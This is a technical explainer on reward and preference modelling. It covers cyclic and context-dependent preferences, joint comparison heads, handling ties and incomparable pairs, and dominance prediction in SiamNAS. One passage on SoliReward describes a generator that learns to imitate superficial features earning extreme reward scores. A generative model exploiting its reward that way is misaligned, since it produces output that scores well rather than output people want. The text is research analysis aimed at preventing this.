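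Cycles probably don't explain the gains. Both benchmarks test whether a model ranks good answers above bad ones, and a single score per answer could do that perfectly. The longer encoding may instead be easier to train or give the model more capacity.

### The price of allowing cycles

Reinforcement learning usually needs one number for each answer, and a comparison that allows cycles doesn't supply one. A common substitute is the share of comparisons that an answer wins against others in its group, but this share depends on which other answers are in the group. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper wins two of its three comparisons against two rocks and one pair of scissors. Against one rock and two pairs of scissors it wins only one of three, so its reward halves although paper hasn't changed.

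Comparing every answer with every other also takes a lot of computation. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on reward models for image generation, gives the number of comparisons as *G*(*G* − 1)/2 for *G* answers, which is 120 for a group of 16. Comparing each answer with only a few others takes less computation but makes its reward depend on which others it happens to be compared with. A skew-symmetric head reduces the computation because the encoder processes each answer once and the products are quick to compute.

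As with SortNet, the ranking can also depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose a program looks for the best of three items by comparing two and then comparing the winner with the third. If it starts with rock and paper, paper wins and then loses to scissors. The item that enters last always wins, so starting with paper and scissors would make rock the winner. Counting each item's wins removes the dependence on order, but it leaves all the items tied in a pure cycle like this one.

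One response is to train the language model to produce a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time, rather than a single best answer. Such a mixture is called a Nash equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors, this means playing each move a third of the time. Several recent methods train models this way, and Zhang and colleagues tested their preference model with two such methods.

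They used two sizes of reward model with each method and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference system. After three rounds of training, the general preference model gave a higher win rate than the Bradley–Terry model in all four settings, but its win rate was lower in all four after adjustment for answer length. In one setting, answers averaged 3,249 tokens with the general preference model and 1,969 with the Bradley–Terry model. The higher raw win rates may therefore be due more to longer answers than to better ones.

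### When the best choice depends on context

A fixed score can also fail when nobody's preferences are cyclic. A mediocre goalkeeper may be a better addition to a football team than an excellent striker if the team has no goalkeeper. Each player's value depends on who is already in the team, so no single ranking of players is right for every team. If the data don't record who was already in the team, comparisons made for different teams can contradict one another or appear to form a cycle.

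*A Comparison of Contextual and Non-Contextual Preference Ranking for Set Addition Problems* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2021) studies this problem in the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Eight players build their decks by drafting. Each opens a pack of 15 cards, keeps one and passes the rest to the next player, and this continues until everyone has 45 cards. The data came from 107,949 drafts on a website, with 265 different cards. When they could, players took the most popular card, which fits any deck, 98% of the time. They took the second most popular card, which fits only decks that include white cards, 77% of the time.

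Each choice gives several preference pairs, because the chosen card counts as better than every other card in the pack. Bertram and colleagues trained two networks on these pairs:

- The twin network scores whole decks. It adds each candidate card to the current deck, gives the two resulting decks one score each and compares the scores using the Bradley–Terry formula.
- The triplet network measures how well a card fits the deck. It encodes the current deck, the chosen card and the rejected card separately, using the same weights, and training moves the chosen card's encoding closer to the deck's than the rejected card's.

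With *d* as the distance between two encodings, the triplet network's loss is:

max(*d*(deck, chosen) − *d*(deck, rejected) + 1, 0)

The loss is zero once the chosen card is closer to the deck than the rejected card by at least 1. The network learns to place cards near the decks they complement, so a small distance does not mean that a card resembles the deck.

The table shows how often each network picked the same card as the human player. The baseline is a network from *AI solutions for drafting in Magic* (2020), which learned to predict the chosen card from the current deck without using pairwise comparisons.

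| Network | Correct card | Average distance of the human's card from first place |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline | 48.67% | 1.48 |
| Twin, scoring whole decks | 69.09% | 0.80 |
| Triplet, 2 numbers per encoding | 53.69% | 0.98 |
| Triplet, 256 numbers per encoding | 83.78% | 0.25 |

Both networks take the context into account, since the twin network's score for a deck can reflect any combination of cards. The triplet network's advantage must therefore come from how it represents the context. The size of the encoding matters, because the triplet network did worse than the twin when its encoding had only two numbers. The twin's limited output range may also have hurt its performance. Its scores ran from −1 to 1, so two scores could differ by at most 2, and no predicted probability could exceed 88%. As a result, even the easiest pairs kept affecting the weights throughout training.

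The triplet network still cannot represent a cycle within one context, because each card has a single distance for a given deck, and distances always have a consistent order. The ranking changes only when the deck does. Reward models for text handle context similarly. They take the prompt as input along with each answer, so the same answer can get different scores for different questions.

Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller later used the triplet design for a variant of chess in which players cannot see their opponent's pieces. Each turn, a player may look at one three-by-three area of the board. In *Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2024), the network estimates which of the possible positions is the real one. The player's history of observations replaces the deck, the real position replaces the chosen card, and another possible position replaces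 the rejected card. They trained the network on data from 582,450 games.

On test positions with an average of 1,100 possibilities, the Siamese network ranked the real position first 52.91% of the time. An ordinary convolutional network, which took the history and one position together as input and classified the position as real or not, did so 48.82% of the time. The Siamese network also needed less computation, because it encoded the long history once for all the possibilities. But the two networks differed in their loss as well as their structure, so the four-point gap does not measure the value of the Siamese structure alone. Both networks also give every position a single score within its context, so neither can produce cyclic preferences.

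### Joint comparison of driving scenes

A joint comparison can be more accurate than separate scores even when the preferences are transitive. In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates videos of traffic, including rare events such as a car spinning in place. To improve the videos, they trained a model to judge which of two pictures of a vehicle looked better. A shared encoder processes each picture, and a joint head takes both encodings as input. The model runs the head in both orders and halves the difference between the two outputs, which makes the comparison antisymmetric.

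The researchers also trained a model that used the same encoder but scored each picture separately and subtracted one score from the other. The joint model was right on 95% of held-out pairs, and the separate-scoring model was right on 91%.

Both models are antisymmetric, so antisymmetry cannot explain the difference. The researchers labelled the training pairs without human judges. They generated each scene three times, guiding the video generator with an image for every frame, every second frame or every fourth frame, and always counted the version with more guidance as better. A single score per video could represent these labels perfectly, so cycles cannot explain the difference either.

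One likely reason is that the baseline's head ended in a sigmoid, which kept each score between 0 and 1, while the joint head had no such limit. The gap between two of the baseline's scores could therefore never exceed 1, and its predicted probability could never exceed 73%. The gradient factor 1 − *p* never fell below 0.27 for pairs that the baseline already ranked correctly, so these pairs kept competing with the difficult ones for influence on the weight updates.

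Reading both pictures together may also have made the task easier. Each pair showed the same vehicle in the same frame, so the joint head could compare two versions of one object, while the separate scores had to measure quality on a scale that worked for every vehicle and viewpoint. Retraining the baseline with unlimited scores would show how much each explanation contributes.

The joint model also worked better as a reward. For each scene, the system generated 16 videos, and each video's reward was the share of its comparisons in which the model gave it more than an 85% probability of winning. Zhang, Fan and colleagues show examples in which this produced more realistic vehicles than training on the separate scores. But they used the separate scores directly as rewards, so the two methods differed in the form of the reward as well as the model.

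### The case for keeping a single score

Many researchers keep scalar scores because they doubt that observed cycles reflect anyone's real preferences. Chance alone produces many cycles. If three items are equally good and a judge picks each pair's winner at random, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triples look cyclic.

Pooling data from several people can also produce cycles. Suppose one person ranks three answers *a*, *b*, *c*, another *b*, *c*, *a*, and a third *c*, *a*, *b*. Then two of the three prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*. Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. Each person's ranking is consistent, so a cyclic head would model a cycle that no individual's preferences contain.

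*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested both explanations by having seven language models repeatedly compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. If each item has a fixed score and the noise is independent, then whenever *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c* at least half the time, *a* must beat *c* at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The models broke this rule far more than chance would allow in nearly every case, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. Noise around one ranking therefore cannot explain the models' cycles.

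A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, which supports the pooling explanation. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture reduced to a single ranking, so pooling can't explain every violation. One model needed nearly five rankings for city populations, which have only one correct order, so those rankings probably reflect different mistakes rather than different values.

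Even where the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, a more flexible one may predict worse. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) used statistical tests to reject the model on all eight of their data sets, which ranged from chess to human votes on chatbots. They then compared Elo ratings, which give each player one number, with two methods that can represent cycles. One gives each player a vector, and the other records a separate win rate for every pair of players. The table shows each method's average loss when predicting the next result on four of the data sets. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693.

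| Data set | Games per player | Elo | Vector | Separate rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Chatbots | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Tang and colleagues attribute Elo's success to a shortage of data, since a more flexible model has more to learn from the same number of games. This explanation fits StarCraft and tennis, where each player has few games, and Hearthstone, where the flexible ratings had plenty of data and outperformed Elo. It doesn't fit the chatbots, which had the most data but where Elo still did well. The chatbots' departures from a single ranking may be too small for a flexible model to help.

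Preference data for text are often even sparser. When each answer appears in only one comparison, no three answers have all been compared with one another, so the data cannot contain a cycle. A cyclic head would have to infer cycles from comparisons between other answers, and the data could not confirm them. Damke and Hüllermeier found no consistent advantage for CmpNN over DirectRanker when ranking molecules by numerical properties. They recommend DirectRanker wherever transitivity is a safe assumption, because it can score each item once and then sort the scores.

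The same saving matters in reinforcement learning, where a program may score millions of answers. *IRPM* (2026) trains a model to score answers one at a time because comparing them in pairs during reinforcement learning takes too much computation. *Think Before You Score* also uses separate scores as the reward, but adds pairwise preferences when training the reward model so that it learns to distinguish answers of similar quality.

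## Relabelling pairs that have no winner

Two answers can be so alike that a judge has no reason to prefer either. In HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data from Anthropic, someone asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the person is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they want. The annotator still had to pick a winner. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) uses this pair as an example because the average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.0027 across ten reward models trained on the data.

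If annotators may decline to choose, some pairs will have no winner, and the usual loss cannot use them. Relabelling gives each of these pairs a label that the loss can use. Which label makes sense depends on why the annotator did not choose.

### Ties, undecided annotators and incomparable pairs

In a tie, the annotator considers the two items equally good. An undecided annotator doesn't know which is better, perhaps because the clip is confusing or the subject unfamiliar. In an incomparable pair, neither item is better, but they aren't equal either. For example, one answer may be more accurate and the other easier to follow.

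Correcting a minor error in answer *a* distinguishes a tie from incomparability. If *a* and *b* were tied, the corrected version should beat *b*. If they were incomparable, one correction probably won't settle whether accuracy matters more than clarity, so the pair may still have no winner. More information could help an undecided annotator, but it would not turn an incomparable pair into a tie.

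Christiano and colleagues told their annotators to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and a separate button, "can't tell", if a clip was hard to understand or evaluate. For a pendulum-balancing task, the instructions warned of many ties in which the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" in which it was off the side of the screen. The researchers gave ties a label of one half and left out the "can't tell" pairs. Their paper calls the omitted pairs "incomparable", but under the instructions these were pairs on which the annotator was undecided.

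The distinction between a tie and an undecided annotator is not always clear. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) gives two reasons for ties. The items may not differ in quality, or the judge may be unable to detect the difference. In the second case, the true gap is small but not zero.

### What each rule does to the scores

Let the label *y* be 1 if *a* won and 0 if *b* won, and let the gap be *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*). The loss for one pair is then:

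−*y* log sigmoid(gap) − (1 − *y*) log sigmoid(−gap)

Its slope with respect to the gap is:

sigmoid(gap) − *y*

A positive slope means training lowers *a*'s score relative to *b*'s. The table shows the slope when *a* leads by 1.4 points, a lead that gives *a* an 80% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model.

| Treatment of the pair | Label | Slope at a gap of 1.4 | Gap at which the pull stops |
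|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | None | 0 | Any |
| Label it one half | ½ | 0.30 | 0 |
| Pick a winner at random | 0 or 1 | 0.80 or −0.20, on average 0.30 | 0, on average |
| Force the annotator to choose | 0 or 1 | On average 0.80 − *q* | log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) |

In the last row, *q* is the share of annotators who choose *a* when they must choose. A fifth option is to add a tie outcome to the model, which requires a different loss.

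When a pair is dropped, the gap between its two scores depends entirely on what the network learns from other pairs. This is appropriate when the annotator was undecided and so gave no information about the gap. But a real tie is evidence that the gap is small, and dropping the pair discards that evidence. Developers of language models often drop ties anyway. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Meta discarded pairs with similar answers when it trained Llama 3 on preferences. For Qwen2, Alibaba sampled several answers to each prompt and paired only the best with the worst.

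A label of 0.5 trains the model to give both items in a tied pair the same score. The gradient with respect to the score gap never exceeds 0.5 in size, however large the gap. Even when the scores are equal, each tie has a loss of 0.693, so a model's average loss rises with the share of ties in the data, and comparing losses across data sets can mislead.

Ties are useful only alongside pairs that have a winner, because a reward model can fit every tie perfectly by giving all items the same score. Christiano and colleagues faced this risk in some Atari games, where a simulated judge compared clips by the game's real score and both clips often scored nothing. They considered these ties informative as long as they were not too common.

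*Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions* (2020) mentions picking a winner at random as one way to handle ties, in a setting where ties are rare. On average this has the same effect as a half label, but the slope of the loss for each pair is 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. Even when the two scores are equal, a random winner pushes them apart. Over 100 independent ties, the average slope has a standard error of 0.05, so the noise has little effect on features that many pairs share. A flexible network can still memorise the random winner of a particular pair if it trains on the same data several times. Drawing a new winner on each pass makes this harder, but a half label avoids the problem without extra computation.

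Forcing the annotator to choose has the same effect as picking a random winner only if the annotator has no leaning. Suppose annotators who see no difference in quality pick the longer answer 70% of the time. The loss on these pairs is then lowest when the longer answer's score leads by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, so the reward model learns to favour length from pairs of equally good answers. But a forced choice can also capture a small real difference. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators score videos from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs, and found that people could still see subtle differences between videos with identical scores.

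### When "no winner" becomes a loss

A program may store each judgement as a yes-or-no answer to the question "Does *a* beat *b*?" If the pair has no winner, the answer is no, so the program records a 0. It also records a 0 when the pair appears in the opposite order, because *b* does not beat *a* either.

An antisymmetric head cannot fit both labels, because its two win probabilities must add up to 1. The slopes from the two orders add up to:

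sigmoid(gap) − sigmoid(−gap) = 2(sigmoid(gap) − ½)

This is twice the slope for a half label because the pair appears twice. The head therefore settles at a probability of one half, and the contradictory labels only raise the loss. A head without antisymmetry could instead learn to give both orders a low probability, which is one way to represent a pair without a winner.

If the pair appears in only one order, nothing balances the first 0, and the tie counts as a win for *b*. The loss has a slope of 0.80 at a gap of 1.4 and keeps pushing *a*'s score down even after the two scores are equal. The item listed first is always penalised, so a random order amounts to picking a random winner. But if a company always lists its new model's answer first and the old model's second, every tie counts as a win for the old model.

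Swap augmentation doesn't fix this error, because it turns the 0 for *a* against *b* into a 1 for *b* against *a*, and both copies record a win for *b*. A label of ½ avoids this because its reverse, 1 − ½, is also ½.

### Why half labels fail for incomparable pairs

Let *a* be an accurate answer and *b* a clear one, with neither better overall. Let *a*+ be a slightly improved version of *a*. Everyone prefers *a*+ to *a*, but *b* is incomparable with both. Suppose the data contain each of the three pairs equally often, with a label of 1/2 for the two that involve *b*.

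The half labels pull *b*'s score towards both of the others, so the best place for it is halfway between them. If *g* is the gap between *a*+ and *a*, then *b* is *g*/2 below *a*+ and *g*/2 above *a*. The slope of the total loss with respect to *g* is:

(sigmoid(*g*) − 1) + (sigmoid(*g*/2) − ½)

The first bracket comes from the pair with a winner and widens the gap. The second comes from the two half labels and narrows it. They balance at *g* = 1.51, which gives these predictions:

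| Pair | Judgement | Predicted chance that the first item wins |
|---|---|---|
| *a*+ against *a* | *a*+ always wins | 82% |
| *a*+ against *b* | Incomparable | 68% |
| *a* against *b* | Incomparable | 32% |

No annotator preferred *a* to *a*+, yet the model gives *a* an 18% chance of winning. It also predicts that *a*+ usually beats *b* and that *b* usually beats *a*, though no annotator reported either preference. The chance that *a*+ beats *a* falls as more incomparable items are added, reaching 58% with ten items like *b*, each compared with both *a*+ and *a*.

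Half labels would be a reasonable compromise for real ties. *a* and *a*+ can't both equal *b* if one is better than the other, so at least one of the three judgements would have to be slightly wrong. But when the pairs are incomparable, all three judgements are right, so there is no error to compromise over.

If the program drops the two pairs without a winner, only the preference for *a*+ remains, and the predicted chance that *a*+ wins approaches 100% as training continues. But no comparison then links *b* to the others, so its score depends only on the features it shares with them. The model can still score *b* well above or below *a*, which is also wrong.

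### Giving ties their own probability

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties long before anyone built reward models. Rao and Kupper did so in 1967 by adding a threshold of perception. If the judge perceives a difference smaller than a threshold *α*, the result is a tie. With *A* = e^*r*(*a*), *B* = e^*r*(*b*) and *θ* = e^*α*, their model is:

P(*a* beats *b*) = *A* / (*A* + *θB*)

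P(tie) = (*θ*² − 1)*AB* / ((*A* + *θB*)(*B* + *θA*))

The first formula equals sigmoid(gap − *α*), so an item must lead by *α* to have an even chance of winning outright. For pairs with a winner, this is the same as training with a fixed margin. Meta did something similar for Llama 2, but varied the margin.

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a rule called Luce's choice axiom, by which the odds of *a* winning rather than *b* should equal *A*/*B*. Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule. Davidson kept it and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

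P(*a* beats *b*) = *A* / (*A* + *B* + 2*ν*√(*AB*))

P(tie) = 2*ν*√(*AB*) / (*A* + *B* + 2*ν*√(*AB*))

The parameter *ν* sets how common ties are. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends the model to choices among more than two items.

Both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when ties are impossible, at *θ* = 1 or *ν* = 0. Chen and colleagues chose *θ* = 3 and *ν* = 1, which make two equally good items tie half the time. The table shows what the models predict with these settings.

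| Gap | Rao–Kupper: *a* wins / tie / *b* wins | Davidson: *a* wins / tie / *b* wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1.4 | 57% / 35% / 8% | 45% / 44% / 11% |
| 4 | 95% / 5% / 1% | 78% / 21% / 1% |

Swapping the items exchanges the two chances of winning and leaves the chance of a tie unchanged. The two chances of winning no longer add up to 1, but the score gap still changes sign, so the network remains antisymmetric.

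A tie pulls the scores together in both models, though not equally hard. The slopes of the loss for a tied pair are:

Rao–Kupper: sigmoid(gap + *α*) − sigmoid(*α* − gap)

Davidson with *ν* = 1: sigmoid(gap/2) − ½

At a gap of 1.4, these are 0.50 and 0.17, while the half label gives 0.30. As *ν* approaches 0, Davidson's slope approaches sigmoid(gap) − ½, which is the slope for a half label. Labelling ties one half is therefore the same as using Davidson's model and assuming that ties are extremely rare, even if the data contain many.

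A tie outcome only partly solves the problem of incomparable pairs. If the threshold *α* is large and sharp, Rao and Kupper's model can fit all three judgements about *a*, *a*+ and *b* by putting *a*+ more than *α* above *a*, with *b* between them and within *α* of each. But suppose a further improvement, *a*++, beats *a*+ and is still incomparable with *b*. Then *a*++ must be more than 2*α* above *a*, which is impossible if both are within *α* of *b*.

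### How forced choices distort preference strength

Liu, Ge and Zhu worked out what happens if annotators really follow Rao and Kupper's model but have no tie button. They assume that an annotator who sees a tie picks either answer with equal probability. Half of the ties then count as wins for each side, so a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data learns this probability:

P(*a* beats *b*) + ½P(tie)

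Half labels would lead to the same result. Solving for the gap gives:

learned gap = true gap + log((2*θ* + (1 + *θ*²)e^(−true gap)) / (1 + *θ*² + 2*θ*e^(−true gap)))

The added term always has the opposite sign to the true gap, so the learned preference is too weak. The error is at most log((1 + *θ*²)/(2*θ*)), which is 0.96 for *θ* = 5, and it is largest relative to the true gap when that gap is small.

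| True gap | Learned gap, *θ* = 5 | Share of the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 58% |
| 3 | 2.15 | 72% |
| 6 | 5.05 | 84% |

The distortion doesn't change the order of the two items, so it matters only when a program uses the size of the reward, as reinforcement learning does. Liu, Ge and Zhu point out that 83.6% of the average gaps among the ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF were between −0.6 and 2.94, where the error is a large part of the gap.

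The result depends on Rao and Kupper's account of ties. The table below compares the gaps a Bradley–Terry model would learn when the true gap is 1.4, *θ* = 3 and *ν* = 1.

| How ties arise | Learned gap with half labels or random winners | Learned gap with ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 1.10 | 2.02 |
| Davidson | 0.70 | 1.40 |

If Davidson's model is right, dropping ties causes no distortion, because the remaining pairs follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Half labels halve every reward gap when *ν* = 1, but the program removes this uniform change of scale when it normalises the rewards. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, dropping ties exaggerates preferences and half labels understate them, by amounts that vary with the gap. Dropping ties therefore relies on an assumption about the annotators as much as keeping ties does.

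#### The correction and the experiments

Liu, Ge and Zhu also propose a correction for data collected without a tie button. At each step, the program treats the model's gap as the weakened one, solves the equation for the true gap, and puts this larger gap into the Bradley–Terry loss. By their own equation, this shifts the model's gap in the wrong direction. The loss is lowest when the gap put into it matches the data, so enlarging the gap first makes the model learn a smaller one. In the Rao–Kupper example, plain training gives a gap of 1.10 and the correction gives 0.84, further from the true 1.4. Putting a reduced gap into the loss would recover 1.4.

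With the correction, a small language model ordered 60.4% of test pairs correctly, up from 53.3% without it. This gain isn't evidence that the preference strengths became more accurate, because the correction doesn't change which item in a pair should score higher in the best fit.

In a simulation with a known reward, Liu, Ge and Zhu compared a Bradley–Terry model trained on data where tied pairs were given a random winner with a model that had a tie outcome. The tie model's estimated reward differences were closer to the true ones, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 points on average.

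They then tested ties in text. They had no human data with a tie option, so they asked two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, which pairs in HH-RLHF contained equally good answers. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553, so what counts as a tie depends heavily on the judge. They trained further models on these labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely it is under the model being trained than under a fixed reference model.

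The version with a tie outcome beat ordinary DPO more often as the share of ties in the training data grew, and did best when the data contained only ties. The all-ties result is weak evidence that learning from ties helps, because DPO normally starts from the reference model, where every gap is zero, and the tie loss has zero gradient at that point. A model trained only on ties should therefore not change, so its wins over ordinary DPO suggest that training on arbitrary winners is worse than not training at all.

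### Later results with ties

Chen and colleagues also used DPO when they compared several treatments of ties. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic measure. The best and worst versions formed a pair with a clear winner, and the two versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Ordinary DPO needs a winner in every pair, so for the tied pairs they chose the version with the slightly higher score.

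Adding these pairs, with their near-arbitrary winners, to the training data for ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions, trained with the same tied pairs, did about as well as DPO trained without ties and stayed closer to the reference model. The table shows the average score gaps on new Chinese–English pairs, with standard deviations in brackets.

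| Treatment of ties | Gap on clear pairs | Gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 8.2 (12.0) | 0.7 (13.2) |
| Included with a winner | 2.4 (3.3) | 0.4 (4.8) |
| Rao–Kupper | 2.9 (4.3) | 0.0 (1.3) |
| Davidson | 4.6 (5.8) | 0.0 (2.0) |

When tied pairs were left out of training, their gaps were as widely spread as those on clear pairs. They averaged close to zero only because large positive and negative gaps cancelled. The model became very confident about pairs with almost no difference in quality, as one would expect if dropped pairs have no effect on training.

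Liu, Liu and colleagues supplied the human data that the earlier study lacked. Professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs of videos on visual quality, motion and how well they matched the prompt, and could call a tie. A plain Bradley–Terry model gave many tied pairs sizeable reward gaps. A Rao–Kupper model with *θ* = 5, which assumes that equally good videos tie two thirds of the time, gave most tied pairs gaps near zero and kept large gaps for clear preferences. The plain model's loss covers only pairs with a winner, so the comparison shows that training on ties helps, but labelling ties as one half might have worked as well. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a video generation system, also uses a Rao–Kupper model with *θ* = 5.

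*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses half labels, but only for some equal pairs. Annotators gave each video a pass or a fail on criteria such as whether it obeys physical laws. A pass beats a fail, and two passes form a tie. Two fails are not paired, because one video may be far more deformed than the other even though they have the same label.

The reward model was almost equally accurate with the half-labelled pairs (78.3%) and without them (77.6%). But when the researchers used it to train a video generator, the generator scored 0.900 with the half labels and 0.869 without them on a benchmark of how realistic people look. Its motion score, from the reward model of Liu, Liu and colleagues, was 0.33 with them and 0.17 without. Lian and colleagues explain that training on wins alone puts no limit on how much the scores of good videos can differ, so a few can get very high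 scores for superficial features, and the generator learns to imitate those. Half labels reduce these extreme scores, a benefit that testing accuracy on pairs with a winner would not show.

### Whether equal pairs belong in training

Köppel and colleagues argue for leaving pairs of equally relevant pages out of DirectRanker's training, because such pairs have no correct order. Requiring the network to give both pages the same score would bring no benefit and would leave the network less free to learn scores that separate relevant pages from irrelevant ones.

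Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-oriented Order Learning for Facial Beauty Prediction*, take the opposite approach. Their network compares photographs of faces that volunteers had rated from 1 to 5, and its three outputs are "lower", "higher" and "about equal" (a difference of at most 0.2 points). Random pairing would produce few equal pairs, and the network would overfit the other two outcomes. They therefore choose pairs so that about a third are equal and each face appears about equally often. They ablate other parts of the method but not this balancing, so the paper doesn't show how much it contributes.

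DirectRanker only has to produce an order, while Liang and colleagues estimate a new face's rating by comparing it with reference faces whose ratings they know. For them, "about equal" is the most informative result because it places the new rating close to a known one. Their comparison head also uses ordinary layers with a separate output for equality, which it can't learn without examples, whereas a head that subtracts two scores can represent equality without training on it.

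*DOSE* (Sahu, Hayashi and Nagahara, 2026) combines the two approaches to learn disease severity from pairs of medical images. It leaves ties out of the ranking loss but uses them to pull the encodings of equally severe images together. After training, it divides the scores into grades, with a penalty for each boundary that separates a tied pair. On three sets of images, the accuracy of these grades was within about one percentage point of that of a method that set the boundaries without using ties. The researchers created the ties from existing grades, so the labels lacked the disagreement that real annotators would add.

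Köppel and colleagues' argument holds for sorting but not for training on a reward. A search engine can show two equally relevant pages in either order, but a program trained by reinforcement learning will learn to favour whichever item scores higher, even if the two are equally good. Ties are the only labels that directly discourage score differences between equally good items, so anyone training on the learned reward has good reason to keep them, provided that the annotators really meant "equally good".

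## Giving incomparability its own outcome

Suppose someone compares two clips of a self-driving car. In the first, the car arrives sooner, and in the second, it keeps a safer distance from other traffic. If they care about both speed and safety but have no fixed rule for trading one against the other, the two clips are incomparable.

One item dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Let *δ* be the first item's speed and safety scores, in that order, minus the second's. If *δ* is (3, 3) or (3, 0), the first item dominates. If *δ* is (−3, −3), the second dominates. If *δ* is (0, 0), the items are equal, and if it is (3, −3), they are incomparable.

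Giving each item a list of scores solves the problem that half labels and tie thresholds could not. Suppose the accurate answer *a* scores 3 for accuracy and 0 for clarity, while the clear answer *b* scores 0 and 3. If *a*'s accuracy rises to 3.5, then to 4, each new version dominates the one before, but all of them remain incomparable with *b*, however much the accuracy improves.

Swapping the items reverses the sign of every difference. "Better" and "worse" must therefore trade places, while "equal" and "incomparable" stay put:

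P(better | *δ*) = P(worse | −*δ*)

P(equal | *δ*) = P(equal | −*δ*)

P(incomparable | *δ*) = P(incomparable | −*δ*)

A single antisymmetric output cannot represent all four outcomes. Swapping the two items changes the sign of the output but should not change whether they are incomparable, so incomparability would have to be 0, which already represents a tie.

### How forced choices turn conflict into noise

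People can usually pick a winner if they have to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models this forced choice as a weighing of the two objectives, with a weight that varies a little from one decision to the next. If the weight on speed averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and *δ* is (3, −3), the first item wins whenever the weight exceeds 0.5, which happens about 84% of the time. When *δ* is (3, 3), it wins at any weight.

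The general formula for the chance that the first item wins is approximately:

Φ((*tδ*₁ + (1 − *t*)*δ*₂) / (*τ*|*δ*₁ − *δ*₂|))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *t* is the average weight and *τ* is its standard deviation. The denominator acts as the noise level and is large when the objectives favor different clips. This person knows exactly how the clips differ in speed and safety but still reverses 16% of the choices. A Bradley–Terry model trained on those choices would learn a score gap of 1.67, the same as for a fairly clear preference on a single scale.

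Benavoli and colleagues studied when a robot should leave a decision to a human. In their model, a robot that is certain of the human's utility does better by acting alone if the human's choices look noisy. Forcing the human to choose between incomparable options creates such noise. Letting the human report incomparability removes it, and then no other action dominates deferring to the human.

Experiments support the idea that forced choices are less consistent. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), people who could defer a decision chose more consistently than people who had to choose. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained the behaviour of most people who sometimes deferred better than ordinary utility maximisation did. The difference in consistency seems to have shrunk during the experiment, perhaps because the people who had to choose were working out what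 they preferred.

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) studied choices between monetary gambles. About 40% of participants reported that some gambles were incomparable, but they did so rarely. Forced choices were again less consistent. If annotators behave similarly, a random sample of pairs may contain few incomparable labels.

### SiamNAS: two refusals mean "neither"

*SiamNAS* (Zhou and Ong, 2025) uses a Siamese network to predict dominance between neural network designs, where the goals are a low error rate, few parameters and few arithmetic operations. Zhou and Ong test it on NAS-Bench-201, a table of measured results for designs with six connections, each using one of five operations, which makes 15,625 combinations. The labels come from these measurements, so no human judges the pairs.

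The comparison works as follows:

1. A shared encoder with one layer of 32 neurons turns each design, written as 30 bits, into a list of 32 numbers.
2. The program subtracts the second list from the first to get a difference vector.
3. A head with one hidden layer turns the difference vector into a number between 0 and 1. Rounding gives a yes or no for "the first design dominates the second".
4. Seven such networks, trained separately, vote.
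5. If the majority is yes, the first design dominates. Otherwise the program swaps the designs and takes a second vote. A yes now means that the second design dominates, and another no means that neither does.

This works only because the head is not odd, so it can output no in both orders. With an odd head, "neither" could occur only in an exact tie, because one order would otherwise give yes. Suppose the difference vector contains only the differences in two objectives, and the head outputs yes when the smaller one is positive. For (3, 1), the smaller difference is 1, so the result is yes. For the swapped pair, (−3, −1), it is −3, so the result is no. For (3, −3), the smaller difference is −3 in both orders, so the result is no both times.

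The same freedom lets the network output yes in both orders, which is an error because two designs cannot dominate each other. The program stops at the first yes, so whichever order it tries first then decides the winner. Zhou and Ong do not report how often this happens. Always running both orders would expose these conflicts with little extra computation.

Training also has to handle identical designs. Their difference vector is zero, but a head with biases can turn a zero vector into any output, including a yes. Zhou and Ong argue instead that a zero difference vector must give a no.

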